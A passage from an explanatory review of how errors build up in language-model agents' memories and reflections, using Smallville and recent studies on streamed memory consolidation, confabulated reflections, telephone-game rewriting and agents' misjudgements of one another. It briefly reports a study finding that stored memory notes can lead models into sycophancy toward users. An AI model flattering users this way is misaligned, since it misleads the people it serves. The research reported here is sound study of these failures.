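The calculation also assumes that a conclusion needs all of its citations, but one sound citation out of three might be enough to support it. If any one were always enough, the chance of a sound conclusion would stay at about 95 percent on every level. This holds only if the citations rest on different evidence. Three reflections based on the same misread conversation give no such protection, so double counting is most harmful where an agent appears to have plenty of support.

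Reflections in Smallville can cite observations directly, which keeps N small. A reflection high in the tree might cite one earlier reflection and four observations, so it would be closer to the chain than to the branching tree. The agents reflected only two or three times a day for two days, so their hierarchies may also have been fairly shallow.

### When new observations correct an old error

This arithmetic doesn't account for later corrections, which are possible because Klaus keeps collecting observations. After the deadline, he might go home at six on several evenings, and the model might conclude that he works late only before a deadline. If this newer reflection outranks the old one in later searches, Klaus's plans will start to match his actual habits.

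Correcting an error may not correct every conclusion that depended on it. *PACMI* (2026) describes an agent that uses a memory about a hotel to support a claim, then bases a decision on that claim. The agent later learns that the hotel is sold out on the date in question. A standard search may still return the old memory and the claim, leading to an outdated recommendation. Similarly, "Klaus puts his work before his friends" can stay in his memory stream after his program has recorded a week of evenings when he stopped work early.

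Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*, offer a model that includes both new errors and corrections. (This is a different group from the one behind HaluMem.) They study teams of language-model agents that share a written memory, with one agent dividing a task among the others. They measure error as the gap between the best possible performance and the performance the current memory allows, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version of their model, a round of reflection removes a fraction γ of the existing error and adds a fixed amount ν of new error:

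next error = (1 − γ) · current error + ν

Each round adds ν to the error and removes more when there is more to correct. The error therefore rises when it is below ν/γ and falls when it is above. At ν/γ, the amounts added and removed are equal, so the error stops changing.

For example, let γ = 0.20 and ν = 0.05, so the error settles at 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. The table shows the error for one agent that starts at 0 and another that starts at 0.65. The last column shows the second agent's error if it adds no new error but still removes 20 percent of the existing error each round.

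| Rounds of reflection | Unchecked, starting at 0 | Unchecked, starting at 0.65 | No new error, starting at 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

At the same rates, unchecked reflection helps an agent with a poor memory but harms an agent with a perfect one. Either halving the rate of new errors or doubling the rate of correction would lower the final level of error to 0.125.

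In general, ν/γ is only an upper limit. Chen and colleagues first assume that the expected error after each round is no higher than the formula gives, so the error could settle below ν/γ or even disappear. To show that it settles exactly at ν/γ, they also need harmful reflections to keep adding at least as much error as the formula gives. Storing every reflection without a check doesn't guarantee this.

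If γ varies between 0.15 and 0.25 and ν between 0.03 and 0.06, the long-run error lies between 0.03/0.25 = 0.12 and 0.06/0.15 = 0.40. Researchers can estimate these rates by comparing the error before and after each round.

This is difficult for a generative agent because no score measures how well Klaus understands himself, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents have tasks with measurable results. The rates may also change over a long run. Every reflection in the stream competes with new observations for space in the prompt, so γ could fall as old conclusions accumulate. This is an inference from Smallville's design, and the drift model has not been fitted to Smallville.

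### Testing a reflection before storing it

Chen and colleagues also propose testing each reflection before storing it. The system keeps a new reflection only if adding it to the memory lowers the error on a fixed evaluation. If the evaluation is accurate, no accepted reflection can raise the error, so the floor at ν/γ no longer applies. The error approaches zero as long as the model keeps proposing corrections that remove a large enough share of the remaining error.

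The idea was tested with agents in game environments, and the results were averaged over five runs. A reflection counts as harmful here if it increases the task error measured by an independent evaluation.

| Method | Harmful reflections stored | Helpful reflections stored | Final error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reflection | – | – | 0.65 |
| Store every reflection | 100% | 100% | 0.42 |
| Check using text only | 34.5% | 72.8% | 0.28 |
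| Test against the environment | 6.2% | 85.4% | 0.14 |

Even unchecked reflection was much better than none, so these results don't support removing reflection. The check that used only text also helped, although it let through about a third of the harmful reflections and rejected more than a quarter of the helpful ones.

Chen and colleagues prove a limit on checks that use only text. Two simulated towns could produce exactly the same conversations even though the cafe opens on Sundays in only one of them. A judge that reads only the conversations can't tell the towns apart, so it must treat the reflection "the cafe is open on Sundays" the same way in both. However capable the judge is, it can't be sure of reducing the error in both towns unless it can also visit the cafe. The result doesn't apply when the text contains enough to settle the question, as a complete mathematical proof does.

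In Smallville, the game server's records of Klaus's location could show whether he works late every night, but no comparable record could show whether he values his work more than his friends. Conclusions near the top of a reflection hierarchy are therefore likely to be the hardest to test.

A test result can also go out of date. In one experiment, the best choice changed after ten rounds while the agents' written memory stayed the same. The text-only check didn't detect the change within 20 rounds. With a check against the environment, the agents switched to the new best choice in 2.5 rounds on average if the system re-scored its old memory under the new conditions, and in 7.8 rounds if it kept the old score. A reflection about Klaus's habits that was accurate before his deadline would likewise need a new test afterwards.

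### Beliefs that prevent their own correction

The drift model assumes that corrections keep arriving. Some false beliefs stop them by changing what the agent does. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) calls this self-reinforcing error and gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a software service always fails with a certain setting. The agent then avoids using the service with that setting and never finds out that it works. For this belief, γ is zero, and the error lasts as long as the memory does.

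Du points out that requiring the agent to cite evidence won't necessarily solve the problem. The agent may have seen three real but unrepresentative failures, for example because the service was briefly down. It could cite all three accurately and still have no reason to try again. An agent that avoids a neighbour could likewise miss the chance to revise its opinion of her. Klaus's belief can have a similar effect without any deliberate avoidance, because plans based on it leave no free evenings that would count as evidence against it.

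*Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports a test of such a belief. The agents in this study learn by writing notes in memory files, and one of their tasks is to build tall towers. Agent 7 was among the weakest builders in its group, even though it knew how to break rocks and so shouldn't have lacked blocks. It had written in its notes that placing blocks couldn't stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, its tallest-tower score rose significantly. This is good evidence that the belief was making the agent build worse, since the researchers changed the notes directly. However, the experiment covers only one agent, and some of the others had recorded no false beliefs.

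Contrary evidence doesn't always correct an error, because an agent can attribute the evidence to another cause. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a task in which the rules forbid paying for a changed reservation with a travel certificate. The agent tries to pay that way, and the system rejects the payment. The agent might then conclude that it acted in the wrong order, and store advice to rearrange the steps and retry with the same forbidden method. The paper calls this a Self-Confirmation Trap, in which the stored lesson recommends repeating the mistake that caused the failure.

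An agent may keep a false belief even when its prompt contains the correct information. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) analysed old logs of agents that write a reflection after each failed attempt at a household task in a text-based game. The agents used gpt-3.5-turbo, which also ran Smallville. Of the 50 tasks that needed at least one reflection, 16 had what they call frozen memory, meaning at least half of the later reflections were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on these tasks named the correct object. In the worst case, the task was to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The game repeated the correct instructions before every attempt.

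To test whether the false memories caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 tasks again and erased the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first try, compared with seven and eight attempts when it had its memory. It still did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts. This supports a causal role for memory in the two tasks but not in the rest, which may have been too hard. The paper's figures for the original runs are also inconsistent. It reports that the frozen tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve, but also that the agent solved none of them within ten.

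A newer model, gpt-4o-mini, named the correct object in every reflection but also solved only two of the 16 tasks. Mistakes like naming the wrong object are harder for generative agents to avoid, because an agent like Klaus isn't given a description of his true habits before each day.

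## Experiments on memory that a model keeps rewriting

A mistaken reflection about Klaus is hard to score because there is no answer key for his character. A puzzle has a known answer, so if an agent can solve it without any memory but fails after reading its own notes, the notes are the likely cause. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to study what happens when a model repeatedly consolidates its experience into general lessons.

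### Puzzles with known answers

Their main test, ARC-AGI Stream, consists of puzzles with small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows ten pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the model has to write a short program that makes the same change. The researchers' software generates each puzzle by combining one of six selection rules with one of seven operations. The rule might select the largest objects, those of one colour, or those inside a frame. The operation might recolour, mirror or hollow out the selected objects. Because the researchers know which rule and operation produced each puzzle, they can tell when a memory has mixed up two kinds of puzzle.

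The model writes lessons from past puzzles and reads them before it tries new puzzles. A typical lesson has a "When to use" part, which describes the puzzles it applies to, and a "Strategy" part, which gives the steps. In the main experiments, the model received the correct solution to each puzzle before it updated its memory, so faults in the lessons couldn't have come from incorrect solutions.

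These lessons resemble Smallville's reflections, and the model can likewise read old ones when it writes new ones.

### One pass or many small updates

GPT-5.4 first solved 19 of these problems without memory. It then built a memory from the correct solutions to the same 19 problems in one of two ways. In one-pass consolidation, it saw all the solutions at once and wrote the memory in a single update. In streamed consolidation, it updated the memory after each problem, starting from the previous version. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 still solved 18 or 19 of the problems with the one-pass memory (the paper gives both numbers), but only 10 (52.6 percent) with the streamed memory.

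Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract that GPT-5.4 "fails on 54%" of the problems, but in the body of the paper 54 percent is roughly its accuracy, which agrees with 10 correct answers out of 19. The abstract appears to give the success rate as the failure rate.

Over ten repeats of the experiment, accuracy averaged 55.8 percent with streamed memory and 70.0 percent with one-pass memory. Streamed memory still did worse, but one-pass memory no longer came close to a perfect score.

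The repeated runs also cast doubt on the starting figure of 100 percent. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5.4 solved the 19 problems without memory over ten runs. They do report that it averaged 58.5 percent, or about 19.3 problems per run, on a larger set of 33 problems, each of which it solved at least half the time. If the 19 problems belong to this set, the other 14 account for at least 7 of the 19.3 solutions, which leaves at most 12.3 for the original 19, or 65 percent. In that case, the perfect score was partly luck, and the model would tend to solve fewer of the same problems on another run, with or without a memory.

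The larger set therefore gives a better measure of the damage:

| Memory | Average accuracy over ten runs | Problems solved at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Consolidated, after 1 pass through the problems | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Consolidated, after 10 passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

Scores varied by about 5 points from run to run, so the small drop after one pass could be chance, while the 20-point drop after ten passes almost certainly isn't.

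The last column shows damage that isn't visible in the average. After a single pass, GPT-5.4 failed all ten attempts at 11 of the 33 problems. On a problem it solves half the time, it would fail all ten attempts only about once in a thousand cases. But its average had barely changed, so the memory must have made it more reliable on the other 22 problems, which it solved about 83 percent of the time.

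Zhang and colleagues found similar declines on three other benchmarks. In ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, agents with streamed memory scored 17 to 38 points lower than agents whose memory was built from the whole batch at once. In ScienceWorld, a game of simple science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then fell. In WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent completed 64 percent of its purchases perfectly with a memory built from 8 examples, but only 20 percent with a memory built from 128, the same as with no memory.

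A long prompt can also distract a model, so the researchers tested this separately by padding the puzzle prompts with thousands of unrelated problems, up to about 790,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 lost 3.6 points and GPT-5.5 lost 2.2, too little to explain the results.

In another test, an automatic optimizer searched for a better prompt to use with a memory that had gone through ten passes. The prompt it found raised accuracy from 47.9 to 66.3 percent. It told the model to treat the stored strategy as a tentative hint and ignore it if it conflicted with the examples. This suggests that GPT-5.4 could still solve many of the puzzles but had been following bad advice from the memory.

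### Stronger models

Zhang and colleagues tested whether stronger models take better notes by giving four models full control of their own memories through OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. The models could inspect, revise and delete anything they had written, and each had its maximum reasoning budget. The table shows their accuracy on 50 problems.

| Model | No memory | Best score during the run | After 400 updates |
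| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four rose and then declined. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the best score is the highest of several measurements. A later score will usually be lower by chance, even if the memory is still just as good. GPT-5.5 declined by six problems and Claude Sonnet 5 by five.

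It is safer to compare the final scores with each model's score without memory. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended below that level, GLM 5.2 matched it, and Claude Sonnet 5 ended 8 points above it. A caption in the paper wrongly includes Claude Sonnet 5 among the models that fell back to their starting level or lower. GPT-5.5 had the least to gain from notes because it solved most of the puzzles without them, but it still solved five fewer with them.

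More capable models seem to limit the damage. The researchers also tested seven published memory systems on WebShop and on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and computer apps. They ran each system once with the small GPT-5.4-mini and once with Claude Sonnet 5. The drop from the best score to the final one was smaller with Claude Sonnet 5 in 12 of the 14 comparisons. With a system called ACE, for example, the drop on AppWorld was 50 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 with Claude Sonnet 5. The one clear exception was Mem0 on AppWorld, where the drop was 6 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 20 with Claude Sonnet 5.

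A good memory can lose most of its benefit when a weaker model keeps rewriting it. GPT-5.4 wrote ten general lessons for ALFWorld, and the open model Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 tasks with these lessons in its prompt. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, then rewrote the memory 200 times using further successful examples. With the rewritten memory, Qwen3.5-27B completed 22 tasks, only 3 more than with no memory.

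### Which part of an update does the damage

During a streamed update, the model may lose information when it first summarizes an episode, repeat mistakes from earlier lessons that it reads while interpreting new episodes, or damage good lessons by editing them. To tell these problems apart, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and restricted what it could see or do at each update. They then tested it on 50 new puzzles of the same six kinds.

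| What the model may do with its lessons | Can it see earlier lessons when updating? | Accuracy after 400 updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite them in place (the default) | Yes | 43.2% |
| Only add new ones | Yes | 50.0% |
| Add and delete, but not edit | Yes | 64.0% |
| Only add new ones | No | 70.0% |
| Keep raw episodes and write no lessons | – | 76.6% |

With no memory, GPT-5.4 scored 38.6 percent, so even the default version was probably a little better than nothing.

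Zhang and colleagues call in-place rewriting the most damaging single step, but their results support this only weakly. Forbidding rewriting, with everything else unchanged, raised accuracy by 6.8 points, a fifth of the gap between the default score and the score with raw episodes. The default score varied by as much between runs, and the three middle rows of the results table have no error bars. Hiding the earlier lessons raised accuracy more, by 20 points, even though the model wasn't overwriting anything in either version.

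This is the most important comparison in the study for generative agents, because an agent that reads its old reflections while writing new ones can repeat an old mistake even if the program never changes the stored text.

The effect depends on how often the model updates its memory. When GPT-5.4 processed eight puzzles at a time, and so made far fewer updates, hiding the earlier lessons no longer helped and may have hurt slightly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier lessons do some harm but also help, by showing the model where new material belongs. When it couldn't see what it had already written, the model stored nearly five times as many entries and eventually ran out of room in the prompt.

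The researchers attribute the remaining gap between 70.0 and 76.6 percent to information lost in the first summary, but the difference in format may account for most of it. The raw episodes in the table contain working program code, whereas the lessons are in prose. When the researchers stored raw episodes in natural language instead, GPT-5.4 scored 70.4 percent, almost the same as with the hidden-lesson version.

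The "raw" episodes stored for AppWorld were actually summaries that a model had written, one for each attempt. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 91 percent of tasks with similar separate records of each episode, compared with 57 to 75 percent with three systems that merge episodes into shared lessons. Summarizing each episode once seems to do much less harm than repeatedly merging many episodes. But merging isn't always worse. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74 percent with ACE's lessons and at most 70 percent with the episode records.

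### Misgrouping, lost conditions and overfitting

The stored lessons show how the model went wrong. Misgrouping happens when it combines episodes with different underlying rules. After ten passes through the 19 problems, which covered all six selection rules, one memory had shrunk to a single lesson about finding a frame, erasing everything outside it, and hollowing out the objects inside. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 a new puzzle in which it only had to erase every object of one colour. Its program worked on all ten test grids without memory, but with the memory it treated one of the coloured shapes as a frame and failed on all ten.

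When GPT-5.4 could keep raw episodes and choose whether to consolidate them, it could tell the puzzle types apart, but it had stored examples of all six only after seeing 568 puzzles. When it had to write lessons after every eight puzzles, it often merged types that it would otherwise have kept separate.

Other lessons lost the conditions under which they applied, a form of abstraction drift. GPT-5-mini rewrote its notes 50 times while seeing the same puzzle, which was to recolour the largest object. The first version mentioned "max size". The last referred to "the maximum value of a derived per-object numeric attribute", which isn't false but omits the useful detail that the attribute is size.

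The memory that GPT-5-nano rewrote 200 times contains a more harmful example. In some ALFWorld tasks, the agent must examine an object under a desk lamp. By the end, 21 of the 38 lessons began with advice to always light the target with the lamp, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks needed a lamp. Two lessons were identical. The rewrites had also removed a useful tip from an earlier version, that an agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside.

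A popularity score can hide this kind of loss. ExpeL, another memory system, counts votes for each lesson but keeps the count when the model replaces the text. Its top lesson started with 28 votes and gave specific advice about examining one object with another. After 200 updates, it had 99 votes and recommended actions that "directly advance the current subgoal", which gives an agent no guidance. Most of those votes were for earlier versions of the text. Smallville's program avoids this particular mistake because it gives each new reflection its own importance score.

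Overfitting is the opposite problem, in which a lesson is too narrow. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave a model puzzles from a single family. It still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations, because its lessons described the examples it had seen rather than the method behind them. A town agent with a fixed routine might have the same problem. If Isabella meets a neighbour only at the cafe counter, her reflections may describe how the neighbour orders coffee, which would be of little use at a party.

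Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 its failed attempts as well as its successes, hoping that it would remove bad lessons from its memory. Instead, it invented two lessons about "glyph-like objects" whose strokes had to be shifted, although no puzzle contained anything like this. The researchers traced the idea to a bug in the failed programs, a line that erased the leftmost cell of a row, which the model had treated as evidence of a rule.

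### False explanations of failure

Dixit and colleagues found an agent writing about a tomato instead of a mug. The agent used Reflexion, a popular design in which an agent reads its reflections on earlier failures before trying again.

They detect frozen memory by comparing the text of each reflection with all the earlier ones, and they count a similarity of at least 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 as a near-copy. They also call a reflection confabulated if it doesn't name the object in the task, which was true of all 121 reflections in the frozen household tasks. This test is easy to apply, but it would count "Next time I should search the drawers first" as confabulated, though that may be good advice. Some of the 121 reflections may therefore be incomplete rather than false.

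Dixit and colleagues suspect that vague feedback causes the problem. In the household game, the agent learns only whether it succeeded, so the model has to guess why it failed. In the old logs, memory froze on 32 percent of the household tasks that needed a reflection and on 82 percent of comparable WebShop tasks, where feedback was similarly vague. The rate was 17 percent in HumanEval, a set of programming problems in which the agent can see from a failed test what its code got wrong. These tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't establish the cause.

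A more direct test changed the feedback on the 16 frozen household tasks. A program searched each attempt's log for repeated actions and actions that had no effect, then listed them in the reflection prompt. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0 to 86 percent, and the share of near-copies fell from 64 to 10 percent. But the new prompt also restated the task and included an instruction to use exact names, which would produce more correct names even without a better diagnosis.

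The agent solved three of the 16 tasks with this feedback and two when the researchers erased its memory. In the additional task, it had been following a search route from a different room layout. Once the prompt listed the failed action, the agent looked for another lamp and completed the task.

The newer gpt-4o-mini named the right object every time, but it wrote its reflections as numbered plans and then copied lines from them as if they were game commands. On one task, the game returned "Nothing happens" for every step of nine attempts in a row.

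*MAR* (Ozer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reflection that replaced the task with a different one. The HumanEval problem "double_the_difference" asks for a function that adds up the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. After a failed attempt, the model wrote that the function should "double the difference of the elements in the list" and rewrote the whole program to do so. The correct description was still available, but the model seems to have made up a new one from the function's name, a mistake similar to Yuriko's about Adam Smith. The paper calls this a recurring failure but gives only one example and no count.

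Wrong feedback can also lead an agent to abandon a correct answer. Asked to name a brewery in Escondido, California, an agent answered "Stone Brewing Co". The scoring program marked this wrong because its reference answer was "Stone Brewing". The agent reflected on its supposed mistake, kept searching for a different brewery, and by the fifth attempt ran out of steps without answering.

An agent can benefit from reflection on average and still get stuck on particular tasks because of it. In the same study, reflection raised GPT-3.5's success rate on HumanEval from 67.1 to 76.4 percent and on 100 difficult trivia questions from 32 to 44 percent.

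### Retelling the same text

Experiments modelled on the children's game of telephone remove the task and study only how a text changes. A model receives a text and produces a new version, and the next call to the model receives only that version.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English documents into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 documents from each of three collections, covering news, books and film scripts. To measure accuracy, they had another model split each new version into individual claims and check them against the original.

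One news item was originally about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After 2 rounds of translation through Thai, the car was worth "up to" £50,000. After 10 rounds, a bus was fined $50,000 because of a falling rock. By round 50, the fine had become compensation and there had been an explosion. By round 100, a small car was receiving the money. The number 50,000 remained throughout, although almost everything it referred to had changed, so a precise figure in an old memory is not a sign that the rest is accurate.

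The rate of loss depended heavily on the language and the model. On news articles, Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy roughly four times as fast through Thai as through French, and Mistral-7B did worse than Llama in both languages. Mohamed and colleagues found that more restrictive prompts and less random output slowed the loss.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied whether repeated rewriting makes different texts converge. They started from 20 human-written texts and ran chains of 50 steps with several models, including gpt-3.5-turbo. They told the model to rephrase the text, continue it, or take inspiration from it. At each step, they measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

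To measure the pull, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final value from its initial value:

final value = I + s · initial value

A slope s near 1 means that differences between the texts persist, and a slope near 0 means that all chains end at about the same value. As an invented example, suppose that positivity is measured from −1 to 1, with I = 0.6 and s = 0.2. A gloomy text that starts at −0.8 ends at 0.44, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.8 ends at 0.76, so the gap between them shrinks from 1.6 to 0.32. A text that starts at 0.6/(1 − 0.2) = 0.75 stays there, and the others move towards that value.

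Perez and colleagues found that the pull was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended, and stronger on toxicity than on length. Results after many steps often differed significantly from results after one, so checking a single rewrite may not show where a chain will end.

Smallville's prompt for "high-level insights" gives the model more freedom than an instruction to rephrase a text without changing its meaning. If the finding by Perez and colleagues carries over, reflections about quite different characters could drift towards similar conclusions, such as that each is dedicated and cares about the community. But they measured properties such as tone and length and did not test whether the texts stayed true.

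Both studies used models from 2023 and 2024, many of them small, so the rates of change they measured may not apply to current models. In a simulated town, the closest parallel to these experiments is news that passes through several agents, since each listener hears only the latest version. Reflections are better protected because the original observations stay in the memory stream.

### From puzzles to a simulated town

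Smallville's memory stream is most like the version of the puzzle experiment in which the model can see earlier lessons but only add new ones, with raw episodes stored alongside. It therefore avoids the damage from rewriting memories in place, but earlier reflections still influence new ones, which seemed to cause most of the loss in the puzzles.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an agent that could read both raw episodes and lessons when solving a puzzle. The raw episodes alone produced nearly all the improvement over having no memory, and the lessons alone produced none. With both, the agent scored a few points higher than with episodes alone, though its performance fell late in the run as the lessons got worse. This suggests that Smallville's observations could limit the harm from bad reflections, provided the observations reach the prompt. A Smallville agent reads only a selection of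 its memory, whereas the model in the puzzle experiments normally read all of it.

The program regenerates the self-summary from memories each time, so the process is closer to a series of one-pass consolidations than to streamed consolidation, though mistaken reflections can still introduce errors. A simulation that stores only a character profile and asks the model to revise it every evening would be much closer to the puzzle experiment's default version, which scored lowest.

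The length of the simulation matters too. The Smallville agents went through only about four to six rounds of reflection, while in several of the task experiments memory helped at first and became less useful only after dozens of updates. Smallville may have ended while reflection was still mostly useful, which would fit the higher believability ratings. But a round of reflection isn't the same as an update in ScienceWorld, so we can't use these results to predict when a town agent would start to decline.

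Unlike the answer to a puzzle, a person can also change, so "Klaus always works late" might be false this week and true next month. A false reflection can even become true by shaping his plans, whereas a lesson about frames has no effect on the next puzzle. But many errors that ruin a puzzle would do little harm in a conversation. If Klaus brings up his research whenever he meets someone, for the same reason that the household agent always reached for the desk lamp, an observer may see a consistent character. Ratings of believability could therefore stay high even as his reflections stop matching his experience.

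Researchers could repeat the puzzle ablation in a simulated town. They could run the same simulation with earlier reflections either visible or hidden whenever an agent writes new ones, then ask the agents factual questions whose answers are in their observations. Park and colleagues' interview study doesn't settle whether hiding earlier reflections changes the agents' answers, because it used memories from a single run.

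## Overgeneralized beliefs about other agents

A generative agent has much less evidence about other agents than about itself. Klaus's memory stream records everything he does, but it records Maria only when she comes within his visual range or talks to him. Any conclusion he draws about her character is based on this small and uneven sample.

### How an agent forms a view of someone else

When John sees his son Eddy in the garden, his view of Eddy is a short summary of retrieved memories. The program finds some of these memories with a fixed template, "What is [observer]'s relationship with the [observed entity]?" It includes the summary in the prompt used to decide whether John reacts and in the prompt used to generate his first line of dialogue.

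Eddy's program then does the same before he answers. In Park and colleagues' example, the summary describes John as caring and interested in Eddy's school work. The interest could come directly from a breakfast conversation in which John asked what Eddy was working on. "Caring" is a broader claim about John's character, and it might come from a seed memory, a reflection or the same breakfast. The model that writes Eddy's reply receives the summary without the memories behind it, so its input doesn't show which of these is the source.

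An agent can remember a detail about another agent without turning it into a judgement. For example, Sam meets Latoya Williams in the park, where she mentions that she is taking photos for a project. The next time they meet, he asks how the project is going.

### From one encounter to a character trait

Small samples produce wrong impressions even when every memory is accurate. Suppose that everyone in a town of 25 is curt in one conversation out of five. An agent who has talked once to each of the other 24 will have met about five people who seemed curt but are no ruder than the rest. If the agent talks to everyone five times, only one or two people will have been curt in most of their conversations.

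Retrieval can make the sample of memories less representative. Smallville's importance score measures poignancy, so one quarrel will probably outrank a dozen ordinary greetings when the program retrieves memories about a relationship. The summary may then make the relationship seem tense even if every statement in it is true.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) tests what models conclude from a single message about a human user, rather than about another agent. In one condition, the user describes a painful event, such as losing a pet, asks for kindness rather than advice, and mentions a hobby where criticism hurts. In the other, the user has suffered a setback because somebody let errors through, and is frustrated at receiving reassurance instead of corrections. Five Claude models each wrote ten memory notes per condition, and the researchers compared the models' later judgements with and without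 the notes. The notes had turned a request that made sense on one occasion into a standing assumption about the user. The researchers conclude that such notes can cause both sycophancy and excessive criticism.

An agent may also have no memories about a topic. The model can then fill the gap with whatever is typical of a shopkeeper or a student, much as it invented an announcement for Sam because candidates often make them.

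### John's claim about Tom's vote

A user posing as a reporter asks John who is running for office. John replies that he, Yuriko and Tom have been discussing Sam Moore and "have all agreed to vote for him because we like his platform". In a sample conversation elsewhere in the paper, Tom tells Isabella that he doesn't like Sam and thinks he is out of touch with the community.

Another published conversation suggests how John could have got this wrong. He asks Tom whether Sam has a good chance of winning. Tom says yes, because Sam has been working hard in the community and will get a lot of support. Tom is predicting the result and praising Sam, but he doesn't mention his own vote. In John's seed memories, he thinks Sam is a kind and nice man, and John and Tom are friends who like to discuss local politics. From the conversation and these memories, a model could easily write that the friends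 all support Sam.

This example shows how a belief could go beyond its evidence, but it isn't a documented error. Park and colleagues don't call John's answer a mistake, and they don't say that the conversations come from the same run. Even within one run, Tom could have changed his mind, or promised John his vote and then complained to Isabella. To tell whether John was wrong, a researcher would need both men's memory streams, including any conversation in which the three friends discussed how they would vote.

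### Negotiations with known priorities

If John was wrong, he may have assumed that Tom shared his own opinion of Sam. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this projection in 160 simulated negotiations over job offers and supplier contracts. Each contract had five issues, and each agent had a private table that divided 100 points among the issues, so the researchers knew what each side wanted before the negotiation began.

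After each negotiation, a model read the transcript along with one side's private table and estimated the other side's priorities. It identified the other side's top priority 51.2 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue in every contract, but the model recognised this only 36.9 percent of the time. Its stated confidence was almost the same when it was right about the top priority (0.537) as when it was wrong (0.520).

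To test for projection, Li and colleagues gave the same transcripts to a reader that had taken no part in the talks but had its own points table. The reader named the partner's top priority correctly 66.6 percent of the time when its table matched the partner's, and 51.6 percent when its table was inverted. The transcripts were identical, so the reader's own interests must have influenced its answers. The baseline for this kind of reader was 53.8 percent, so most of the gap comes from readers whose own preferences happened to be the right answer. An agent could likewise seem perceptive about friends who resemble it and do much worse with everyone else.

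Labels had less effect. Describing the partner as senior or junior made no difference to how often the model found the top priority. But with the "senior" label, the model's estimate of the lowest score the partner would accept was 1.1 points higher out of 100, although the label was unrelated to the true figure. This is a very small stereotype, and Li and colleagues point out that it isn't evidence of how models treat demographic labels.

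*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) studies group bias more directly by testing whether a simple group boundary is enough to make agents favour their own side, and how this changes when the researchers describe the counterparts as humans. Such favouritism shows that a label affects how agents treat others, but checking whether an agent's belief about a particular member is accurate requires a known truth like the points table.

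Li and colleagues also asked the model what each agent's partner believed about that agent. Its answers matched the partner's reported belief 72.5 percent of the time, although those beliefs were correct only 51.2 percent of the time. They conclude that agents track what is said in a conversation better than what the speaker actually thinks. However, the same model produced both sets of answers from the same transcript, so some of the agreement may simply reflect consistency in the model's output.

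These agents had no long-term memory and wrote no reflections, so their errors came from reading a single conversation. In a simulated town, memory and reflection could make such errors larger.

### Likeability in Project Sid

The company Altera measured views that formed over a longer period in *Project Sid* (2024), a set of simulations in the game *Minecraft*. Fifty agents with different personalities lived on the same map for over four hours, or 12 days of game time, and chose whom to talk to. Each agent wrote summaries of the others, and a language model rated how favourable these were from 0 (hate) to 10 (love). To establish a ground truth, the researchers applied the same rating prompt to each agent's written personality traits.

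The agents were fairly good at telling likeable characters from unlikeable ones. Among the 31 agents about whom at least five others had formed a view, perceived likeability had a correlation of 0.81 with true likeability. The correlation was 0.62 in a version without the social modules, which track other agents' feelings and intentions.

The size of the differences is another matter. The fitted line for the full version is

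perceived likeability = 4.33 + 0.373 · true likeability

and without the social modules it is 4.30 + 0.161 · true likeability. The table shows what these lines predict for three agents.

| True likeability | Perceived, with social modules | Perceived, without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 7.3 | 5.6 |

Even with the social modules, a thoroughly unpleasant agent gets a neutral rating on average. In these results, the modules mainly improve the ratings of likeable agents and don't lower anyone's, although the report says they let relationships develop in both positive and negative directions.

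Averages also hide the errors of individual observers, which matter most here. If one neighbour adores an agent and another wrongly despises it, the average may be close to the truth. The correlation falls to 0.65 when the sample includes agents with only one observer, and rises to 0.91 for the 18 agents with at least 11 observers. Averaging probably explains part of this rise, but agents with many observers also tend to be more sociable, which gives others more evidence about them.

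The test also treats written traits as the truth, but an agent described as hostile may have behaved well for all 12 days. Neighbours who rated it as pleasant would then be marked wrong, although they had judged its conduct correctly.

### Impressions in a Survivor game

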